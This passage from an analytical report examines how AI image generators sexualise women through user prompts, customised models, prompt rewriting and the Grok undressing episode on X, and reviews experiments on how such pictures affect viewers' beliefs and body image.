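The list also doesn't show how common such requests are. A coefficient measures how well a word separates women from men, and a fairly rare word can do this well. The 1.8 million prompts came from only 10,380 people, or about 175 each, so a few enthusiasts typing variations on one idea could have put "warframe" or "giantess" on the list. The researchers didn't know the users' gender.

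### How requests become defaults

On CivitAI, a website where people share pictures and customised image models, many prompts are openly sexual. For *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) collected 6.1 million different prompts from the site and split them into phrases. The most common phrases were generic praise such as "masterpiece", but the top 15 also included requests for a person who looks at the viewer, smiles, or has long hair or large breasts. So when an image shows a woman looking at the viewer instead of at her work, the user sometimes requested that pose.

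In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 40 million pictures and 230,000 models and add-ons from CivitAI. The share of pictures that the site rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Of the models that creators tagged "woman", 21% also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". The difference between women and men was smaller in a sample of about 40,000 pictures, where 85% of those showing women and 74% of those showing men had an NSFW rating, but women appeared about six times as often.

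The researchers also gave the one-word prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded standalone models, with the same starting noise for each. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The difference was milder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, on which most of these models are based.

Neither prompt asked for nudity. The people who customised the models had in effect already chosen it, and anyone who downloads one of these models gets those preferences by default. The test was small, and users had probably chosen the models partly for their sexual content, so the results can't be applied to commercial systems.

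### Lensa

Users of the photo app Lensa uploaded photographs of themselves, paid a small fee and chose themes such as "Fairy Princess", "Superhero" and "Astronaut" instead of typing a prompt, as Miltner (2024) explains in *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, a study of the app's press coverage. Lensa then used Stable Diffusion to make 50 to 200 portraits, which it called Magic Avatars.

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried the app in December 2022. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in extremely skimpy clothes and overtly sexualised poses. Some of her colleagues got flattering pictures of themselves as astronauts and warriors.

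Heikkilä's article doesn't give the sex of these colleagues, though later retellings sometimes describe them as men. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and another colleague with Chinese heritage got similarly sexualised avatars, while a white female colleague got only a couple of nudes. The comparison between colleagues therefore mixes the effects of sex and ethnicity.

In another, more informative comparison, Heikkilä told the app that she was male. It produced clothed avatars of her in neutral poses, several wearing a white coat like a doctor's or a chef's, but she still got some female nudes.

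In a follow-up for MIT Technology Review (2022), Heikkilä writes that Lensa's male setting probably used a different set of prompts. If so, switching settings changed more than one word, and the nudity could come from Stable Diffusion's associations, the hidden prompts or both. Prisma Labs, which makes Lensa, blamed unfiltered web data and said that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders. Stability AI pointed out that it had released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter, which Lensa apparently didn't use.

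Even naming an outfit didn't always prevent nudity. In *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs*, the photographer Hannah Rooke describes uploading 30 clothed photographs of herself to another app, Photo AI. She asked for pictures of herself in a blue yoga outfit in front of the Taj Mahal, and one showed her topless. The app's founder replied that Google's NSFW detector had missed the picture and that the company had since banned more prompts. These are individual experiences with early apps, so they don't show how often this happened.

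### Automatic prompt rewriting

Many current systems also use a language model to expand short prompts before the image model receives them. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which documents the process for DALL-E 3, gives an example in which the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes 86 words, with a sunset, parks and a snow-covered mountain added. Microsoft said the rewriting was meant to make pictures safer, more diverse and higher in quality, and its customers could not switch it off.

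Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, but automatic prompt rewriting continues. According to OpenAI's documentation for its GPT Image models, a language model revises the user's prompt "for improved performance". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A similar addition to a prompt for a female carpenter could easily affect her expression or hair.

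OpenAI lets developers read the rewritten prompt but doesn't document the instructions the language model follows when rewriting it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues audited three commercial systems for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). They note that developer interfaces show rewritten prompts, but the web pages most people use do not. They had also planned to test xAI's system, but around March 2026 xAI began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

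One of their examples shows how much detail a rewriter can add about women and men. The prompt for Google's Imagen 4 was "a couple". The rewritten version described a man and a woman on a beach at sunset, him in a linen shirt with rolled-up sleeves and her in a white sundress with "long, flowing brown hair". An image model that followed this text would produce a rather stereotypical woman even if it had no bias of its own.

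A study that doesn't record the rewritten prompt can't separate the two models' contributions. Suppose that a rewriter adds "flowing hair" to a share $a$ of prompts for a female carpenter. The image model shows flowing hair with probability $h$ when the text mentions it and $d$ when it doesn't. The share of pictures with flowing hair is then

$$H = a\,h + (1 - a)\,d.$$

If $a$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0.9 and $d$ is 0.3, $H$ is 0.6. But $H$ is also 0.6 if the rewriter never mentions hair and $d$ is 0.6. The pictures would look the same in both cases, but removing the phrase from the rewritten prompts would halve $H$ in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. This problem affects Foka's DALL-E 3 pictures and the Würzburg team's portraits, some of which came from DALL-E 3.

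To separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of the image model, Urman and colleagues gave both original prompts and versions rewritten by OpenAI's system to two image models that don't rewrite text. For prompts set in Australia, kangaroos and the outback became distinctive features only with the rewritten prompts, so they came from the rewriter. For India, the image models also produced some cultural markers, such as bindis, from the original prompts. The study was about national stereotypes, but the researchers note that the same design would work for gender. It would be the right way to find out whether the rewriter or the image model makes tradeswomen look glamorous.

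In some newer image systems, a language model reads the user's prompt together with fixed instructions from the developer and passes the image model a list of numbers, so there is no rewritten text to save. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such systems, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use simpler text encoders. The systems with a language model produced pictures that were more skewed in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. For instance, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

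The two groups of models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the language models are the cause. A second test is more convincing because it uses the same model throughout. When Park and colleagues removed the developer's fixed instructions, neutral job titles became less strongly associated with one gender in the numbers that the image model receives. The researchers didn't measure sexualisation.

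### Grok and sexualisation on request

In the largest recent case of sexualised AI pictures, users asked for them. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users of the social network X edit any posted picture with one click, using xAI's chatbot Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimates in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute.

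The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok had made in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The margin of sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 30,000 pictures either way, which is very small. Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more, although it had an accuracy score of 95% on a measure that combines missed pictures and false alarms.

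The group counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary photograph of someone in swimwear on a beach would count. The total also includes pictures of men. An estimated 23,000 of the pictures appeared to show children, based on 101 pictures in the sample, which staff checked by eye.

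On 9 January, xAI limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people in pictures. X had already warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X that month. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published an update on its Grok investigation.

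The 65% figure does not measure how often Grok sexualises pictures by default, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the prompts or the original pictures. It therefore could not tell how many users had asked for sexualised pictures, how many originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented. If 65% of users asked for a sexualised picture and Grok always complied, it could have reached that figure without sexualising any pictures by default. If only 30% asked and Grok always complied, half of the remaining pictures would have to be sexualised by default to reach the same total ($0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$).

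The figure does reflect how much xAI allowed. A developer has to deal separately with requests to undress people and with sexualised defaults, such as a site manager shown in a tank top unasked, because fixing one does not fix the other.

### What wording can repair

Critical prompt engineering uses wording to expose a model's defaults, but users can also use it to avoid them. For a picture of a woman laying bricks, they could specify the features that tend to go wrong:

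| Feature | Possible wording | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "spreading mortar along a half-built wall" | Posing beside the wall |
| Tool | "the blade of her trowel in the mortar" | Holding the trowel as a prop |
| Clothing | "loose work trousers and a long-sleeved shirt" | Tank top, bare midriff |
| Protective gear | "hard hat, gloves and work boots, hair tied back" | Bare head, flowing hair |
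| Gaze | "looking at the wall" | Smiling at the viewer |
| Style | "plain documentary photograph" | Film still or fashion shot |

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* gives similar general advice, telling users to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints, then change one thing at a time. Nobody seems to have tested how much a prompt like the one in the table reduces sexualisation in current models. Tests of single words suggest that wording can matter a great deal and that its effect depends on the model.

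For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 pictures of hospital workers with six open models, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1. They asked for a plain, "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful" portrait of each worker. FLUX.1 showed men in 67% of its "corporate" portraits of surgeons but only 5% of its "beautiful" ones. Qwen-Image made every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman whatever the adjective.

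The researchers measured who appeared in the images, not how sexualised they looked. Still, the word "beautiful" changed the surgeon even though it described the portrait. A user who adds such a word to get a better photograph of a carpenter may instead get a more glamorous carpenter. The effect of wording may also change after an upgrade, since *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that the share of women depended more on phrasing in later versions of Stable Diffusion.

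Many open systems also accept a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. In the usual method, the prediction for the negative prompt, $\epsilon_{n}$, replaces the prediction that ignores the prompt:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{n} + w\,(\epsilon_{p} - \epsilon_{n}).$$

With $w$ above 1, the picture moves towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. A user could put "tank top, cleavage, fashion pose" in the negative prompt to keep them out of the picture. But people often copy stock lists, and "ugly" was among the ten most common negative terms in the prompts that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues collected. Anyone who pastes in a list containing "ugly" is asking for better-looking people, perhaps without realising it. Dinkar and colleagues criticise developers for using negative prompts in a similar way.

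Naming a feature also doesn't guarantee that it will appear. Some older models struggled to put a tie on a woman, and a strong preference model can outweigh the prompt. Park and colleagues found that as prompts became more detailed, the pictures matched them better but showed more bias in the features left unspecified. A prompt that specifies a helmet, boots and trowel may produce a properly equipped bricklayer who is also young, blonde and perfectly made up, unless the user specifies her age and face as well.

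This is a minor nuisance for someone who needs one picture for a safety leaflet, because they can look at the result, add a sentence to the prompt and try again. Rewording the prompt is a weak general remedy, because it only helps users who notice the problem, and they may need to add more words for a female bricklayer than for a male one.

Developers could change how their systems rewrite or interpret prompts, so that users don't have to add the words themselves. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) found that rewriting prompts with a language model made pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux more varied and less biased, though elaborate prompts sometimes led to pictures the user hadn't intended. Park and colleagues had a language model add instructions to each prompt to keep what the user specified and vary the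 rest. "A female data engineer" remained female, but her age, ethnicity and appearance could vary. This reduced bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and increased the computation needed by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA 1.5. Developers could similarly add an instruction to dress both women and men for the job they are doing.

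## Effects on viewers and the dispute over harm

A developer could tell an image model to dress women for the job they are doing. How much this matters depends on what harm the glamorous pictures do, and critics make three separate claims about that:

- the pictures demean women, whatever effect they have on the people who see them;
- they lead viewers to think that women are less competent;
- they make viewers, especially women, less satisfied with their own bodies.

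Someone can accept one of these claims about harm and reject the others. For example, a picture of a site manager in a tank top might demean women even if it changes nobody's opinion of site managers, and a picture of a flawless office worker might leave women unhappy with their looks without demeaning anyone.

### Demeaning whatever the effect

People can object to the image of the carpenter in a tank top because of what it conveys, even if it has no effect on viewers, just as they can object to an insult that its target never hears. Experiments on viewers could not settle an objection of this kind.

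The difficulty is that an image model doesn't intend anything, so it can't itself be disrespectful or careless. When *Playboy* printed the tennis photographs that Nussbaum discusses, an editor chose the pictures and approved the caption. Presumably nobody at OpenAI or Midjourney decided that Foka's carpenter should wear a tank top. But a developer chooses to release a model with known defaults, and an editor chooses to print the result in a leaflet. Those choices can show a lack of respect, or at least of care.

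Repetition also matters, because one picture of a woman posing beside a wall conveys little about women in general. But if a company's leaflets always show men laying bricks and women posing beside them, readers can reasonably take this as a message about who does the work. This version of the argument depends on evidence of how often the contrast occurs, so it is better supported for Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of Venezuelan women, which Ghosh and Caliskan sampled systematically, than for action heroines, whom nobody seems to have counted.

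Döring and colleagues use the term "presentational harms" for the harm that stereotyped pictures do, but their explanation, that such pictures can reinforce discrimination, is a claim about effects and needs evidence about viewers.

### Pictures and beliefs about who does a job

The best-known experiments on pictures and gender bias don't measure competence. They measure which people viewers associate with a job.

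Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom completed the task. Each participant looked up 22 occupations randomly drawn from 54 in science, technology and the arts. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, while another searched Google News and uploaded a text. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero.

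The pictures that people uploaded were much more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on this scale. The effect on beliefs was smaller. The group that searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. If one reads the scale as a share of men, a shift from 0.40 to 0.46 is like thinking that 73% of programmers are men instead of 70%. The shift was larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 after texts and −0.62 after pictures.

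Participants rated each occupation after uploading a picture of it, so some may have been describing the picture rather than a settled belief. They also took an implicit bias test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but not significantly more than the text group (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues treat the implicit results as only suggestive.

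AI-generated pictures had a similar effect in an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants saw six photographed faces at a time, one woman and one man from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They made 100 choices before and another 100 after viewing the Stable Diffusion headshots, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group viewed fractals instead. The table's figures for all women are sums of the published ones.

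| Pictures shown between the two rounds | Chose a White man, before and after | Chose any woman, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 32.4%, 38.2% | 46.3%, 41.6% |
| Fractals | 28.4%, 27.3% | 50.8%, 52.2% |

The change for White men differed moderately between the two groups ($d$ = 0.46, p = 0.02). Most of the decline in women's share was among Asian women, whose share dropped from 20.2% to 17.1%, while White women's share barely changed. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

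Both experiments tested representational bias, and sexualisation could affect beliefs quite differently. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that a shortage of women among "competent" people may give viewers a false idea of women's competence. That is plausible, but a viewer who thinks that few women are financial managers need not think that those few are bad at the job, and might even assume that they had to be unusually good to get it. The experiments therefore make it more believable that a glamorous picture of a carpenter could change how people judge female carpenters, but they do not show that it does.

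### A loop between pictures and people

Small effects on viewers could matter more if they accumulate. Weinmann and colleagues propose a "bias-reinforcing circle", in which stereotyped training pictures lead to stereotyped output, and viewers unknowingly absorb the stereotype and make and share more pictures like it. Some of those pictures become training data for the next model. The researchers say they assume this circle, and their study measured only the output.

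Glickman and Sharot tested several steps in a row, though with a simpler task. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "sad" 53% of the time; the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as sad 65% of the time. New participants initially answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. When they saw the network's answers, this rose to an average of 56.3%, and had reached 61.4% by the last block of trials. When participants saw other people's answers instead, and knew they came from people, their bias didn't grow. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the newly biased participants' answers.

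The network exaggerated the bias because the training answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on labels that were accurate except for a bias of 3 percentage points towards "sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. When the labels were random apart from that bias, it answered "sad" every time, since that was the best guess. This result doesn't transfer directly to image generators, because they produce a range of pictures rather than a single best guess.

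The table sets out how well the evidence supports each step of the circle.

| Step | Evidence | Evidence on sexualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped training pictures lead to stereotyped output | Strong correlation between LAION's data and Stable Diffusion's output in the share of women | Indirect, mainly from CLIP |
| Viewers don't notice the influence | In a task with moving dots, people underestimated the effect of a biased algorithm | None |
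| The output changes viewers' beliefs | The experiment with financial managers | None |
| Those viewers make and share more stereotyped pictures | None in these studies | None |
| The shared pictures enter new training data | Plausible, as billions of AI-generated pictures circulate online | None on whether this increases it |

Even a complete circle wouldn't have to get steadily worse. Suppose that $g_0$ is the gap between women and men in ordinary photographs, for instance in how many wear revealing clothes. The model multiplies the gap in its training data by $a$, and a share $f$ of the next training set comes from the model. The gap in the training data then changes from one round to the next as

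$$g_{t+1} = (1 - f)\,g_0 + f\,a\,g_t.$$

If $fa$ is below 1, the gap settles at $g_0(1-f)/(1-fa)$. With $a = 1.5$ and $f = 0.2$, the gap rises by about 14%, to $1.14\,g_0$, and stops. With $f = 0.7$, $fa$ is 1.05, and the gap keeps growing until nearly every woman and hardly any man is in revealing clothes. We don't know the real values for sexualisation. Changed beliefs could also raise $g_0$ if they led people to take more stereotyped photographs.

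The same process could also reduce bias. In the task with moving dots, people became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm. Weinmann and colleagues cite research in which pictures that contradict a stereotype helped people overcome it. A model that usually showed female carpenters sawing might therefore reduce viewers' bias.

### Viewers' own bodies

Several experiments on body image used pictures closer to those in dispute, showing female participants idealised AI-generated women. In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about AI's role in making the pictures. Body satisfaction fell in both groups (p < 0.001 on two measures), with no significant difference between them, but the informed women lost more trust in technology.

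Everyone in that experiment saw the idealised pictures, so some of the fall could have come from answering questions about their bodies twice in a row. A third group looking at landscapes would have shown whether it did. In *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood*, Dolan (2026) describes another study, in which researchers showed more than 300 women matched Instagram photos of human and AI-generated influencers, and reports that the two kinds may harm body image to a similar degree.

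The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes an experiment on women aged 18 to 31, without naming the researchers. Participants who saw AI-generated women with very thin, toned bodies became less satisfied with their own, even when a clear warning said that AI had made the pictures. Participants who saw women of varied shapes felt better. However, the thin women were exercising, while the others were cooking or painting, so the activity may explain part of the difference. If it does, that would suggest that showing a woman absorbed in a task is better for viewers than showing off her body.

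By contrast, *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students* (Kaplan, 2025) found no significant effect when it compared pictures of celebrities, AI-generated celebrities and travel scenes. But its 125 students were divided among four conditions, with about 31 in each. A comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, of about $d$ = 0.7, so the study is weak evidence against the others.

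Social comparison may explain why labels help so little. *Upward comparison predicts an increase in state body dissatisfaction after fitspiration exposure* (Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues, 2025) links the dissatisfaction that women feel after seeing toned, athletic women to comparing themselves with someone they think looks better. Viewers can make that comparison whether or not the person is real. Labels on retouched photographs usually didn't help even before AI-generated pictures became common. A review reported by Medical Xpress (2019) found 11 studies in which they made no difference to body dissatisfaction, three in which they helped and one in which they made it worse. A very specific label may draw attention to the parts of the body that viewers can't match.

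Short captions expressing appreciation of one's body may work better than labels. Washington State University's *Positive messages can mitigate harm from objectified fitness posts* (2023) describes an experiment in which such captions helped to offset the negative effect of objectified fitness pictures. Labels are also often missing. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) notes that content which is probably AI-generated still appears unlabelled, despite the platforms' rules.

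AI-generated pictures of oneself, like those that Lensa sold, may have a similar effect when they flatter. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of eight studies, links idealised self-images to distress about appearance. More faithful ones had neutral or even protective effects. In *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, a survey of 302 children in Mexico, average body satisfaction was 3.0 among those with little exposure to generative AI and 2.1 among those with a lot. The survey can't show whether the pictures made the children unhappy or whether children who already disliked their looks were more drawn to the tools.

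Together, the experiments make it likely that idealised AI-generated women lower women's satisfaction with their bodies, at least briefly. But they tested beauty more than sexualisation, and none of the pictures described showed a tradeswoman. A picture of a bricklayer with a model's figure in a tank top probably invites the same comparison as one of an influencer. When a woman is crouching in a hard hat and reflective vest, viewers see less of her body to compare with their own, so the experiments provide little evidence about action-heroine framing in work clothes.

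### Does the action heroine widen women's roles?

The action heroine also has defenders. According to van Raalte and Pheasant-Kelly, action stories treat physical action as a sign of agency, so fighting shows that a woman has the "ability to act in and on the world". In their view, her weapon matters less for the damage it does than as a sign that she intends to take control of the story. Someone could defend Foka's muddy site manager in similar terms. She may look unlike any real site manager, but she doesn't look meek, and a girl who has seen only men run building sites might find her more inspiring than a smiling woman with clasped hands.

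Critics reply that the heroine can be strong only if she is also attractive and wears clothes that show it, while a man can look powerful in a suit or dirty overalls. They argue that presenting her power as something to look at makes it less threatening.

All the pictures in the fitness experiment showed athletic women, so it offers a way to distinguish portraying strength from displaying a body. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the objectified pictures showed scantily clad influencers posing with the focus on particular body parts, sometimes with the face outside the frame. The others could still include tight sportswear, but they showed the whole person and had some other focus. By this standard, a heroine in close-fitting clothes isn't automatically objectified; that depends on whether the picture is about what she is doing.

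A still picture of a carpenter can copy an action heroine's pose but not the story that made her capable. It also loses some of the ways in which films undermine her, because making her power look accidental or temporary takes a plot. It can still eroticise her, since that needs only a costume and a camera angle. Evidence about films is therefore a poor guide to such a picture, and probably overstates how empowering the heroine would be on a leaflet. A viewer who recognises Lara Croft's pose might remember how capable Croft is, but her skills as an adventurer don't suggest that someone is good at construction work.

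A still picture can show agency in other ways. A carpenter's tool can serve the same purpose as a heroine's weapon, since a saw halfway through a plank shows that her actions have an effect. Showing her with other women would also help, as it does for heroines on screen. Three women framing a roof would be harder to see as a novelty than one woman balancing on a beam.

An experiment could test both sides of this debate. Researchers would make four pictures of the same carpenter, either sawing or crouching dramatically, and either in work clothes or in a tank top. They would make the same four of a man. Each participant would see one picture and rate how well the person probably does the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect of clothing ($d$ = 0.3), they would need

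$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 174$$

ratings of the woman in each type of clothing. If the crouch raised her ratings and the tank top lowered them, both the heroine's defenders and her critics would be partly right.

### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics argue that image models merely mirror existing media. This is partly true, and human and AI-generated influencers seem to affect women similarly, which weakens the idea that AI poses a special danger. But even a perfect copy of a harmful picture would be harmful, and existing media can be inaccurate. Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures from Google Images with American census data for 685 occupations. On their scale, the average occupation was about 54% male in the census and 57.5% male in the pictures, so a model that copied those pictures perfectly would still misrepresent the workforce. Scoring models can also introduce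 bias, as when steering with PickScore removed more clothing from women than from men.

The argument is stronger when it concerns what the models should show instead. Döring and colleagues point out that diverse pictures may encourage more people to enter a profession, but may also hide how unequal it still is. Corrections can also go badly wrong, as when an image generator depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian women. This dilemma is real for representational bias but hardly arises for sexualisation, because dressing a female bricklayer for bricklaying is both more accurate and more respectful.

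Many users also want glamorous pictures, judging by the prompts on CivitAI, and Guilbeault and colleagues think that audiences' preferences help to explain the bias in ordinary online pictures. This demand is a good reason to let adults request glamorous pictures of fictional people, but a weak reason to give them to someone who asked for a picture of a carpenter. The people affected often did not choose the picture, as when an editor likes the woman in the tank top and puts her in a leaflet for apprentices.

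The suspicion that critics read sexuality into strength has some basis. Foka's general claim about sexualisation fits only three of the eight published pairs, and Xie and colleagues objected both to warriors in curved armour and to warriors who looked too much like men. The natural check is whether observers agree about which women look sexualised, and the evidence is mixed. Two trained coders using the codebook from Döring and colleagues agreed very closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect), but they were coding pictures about menstruation for an educational brochure, where sexualised women may have been rare and easy to spot. Dinkar and colleagues' raters, who saw a wider range of pictures, agreed only moderately. Critics' objections are therefore easier to defend when they cite a specific detail, such as a bare midriff on a building site, than when they cite a fierce expression.

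Finally, image models idealise men too, as the University of Toronto study and Dinkar and colleagues' ratings suggest, and such pictures can also harm men. *Fitspiration images harm body image* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which both women and men had a better body image after seeing body-positive content than after idealised fitness content. The harm to body image is therefore wider than critics of the pictures of women usually suggest. That men are idealised too does less to answer the complaint about women at work, because a muscular bricklayer still looks able to do his job.
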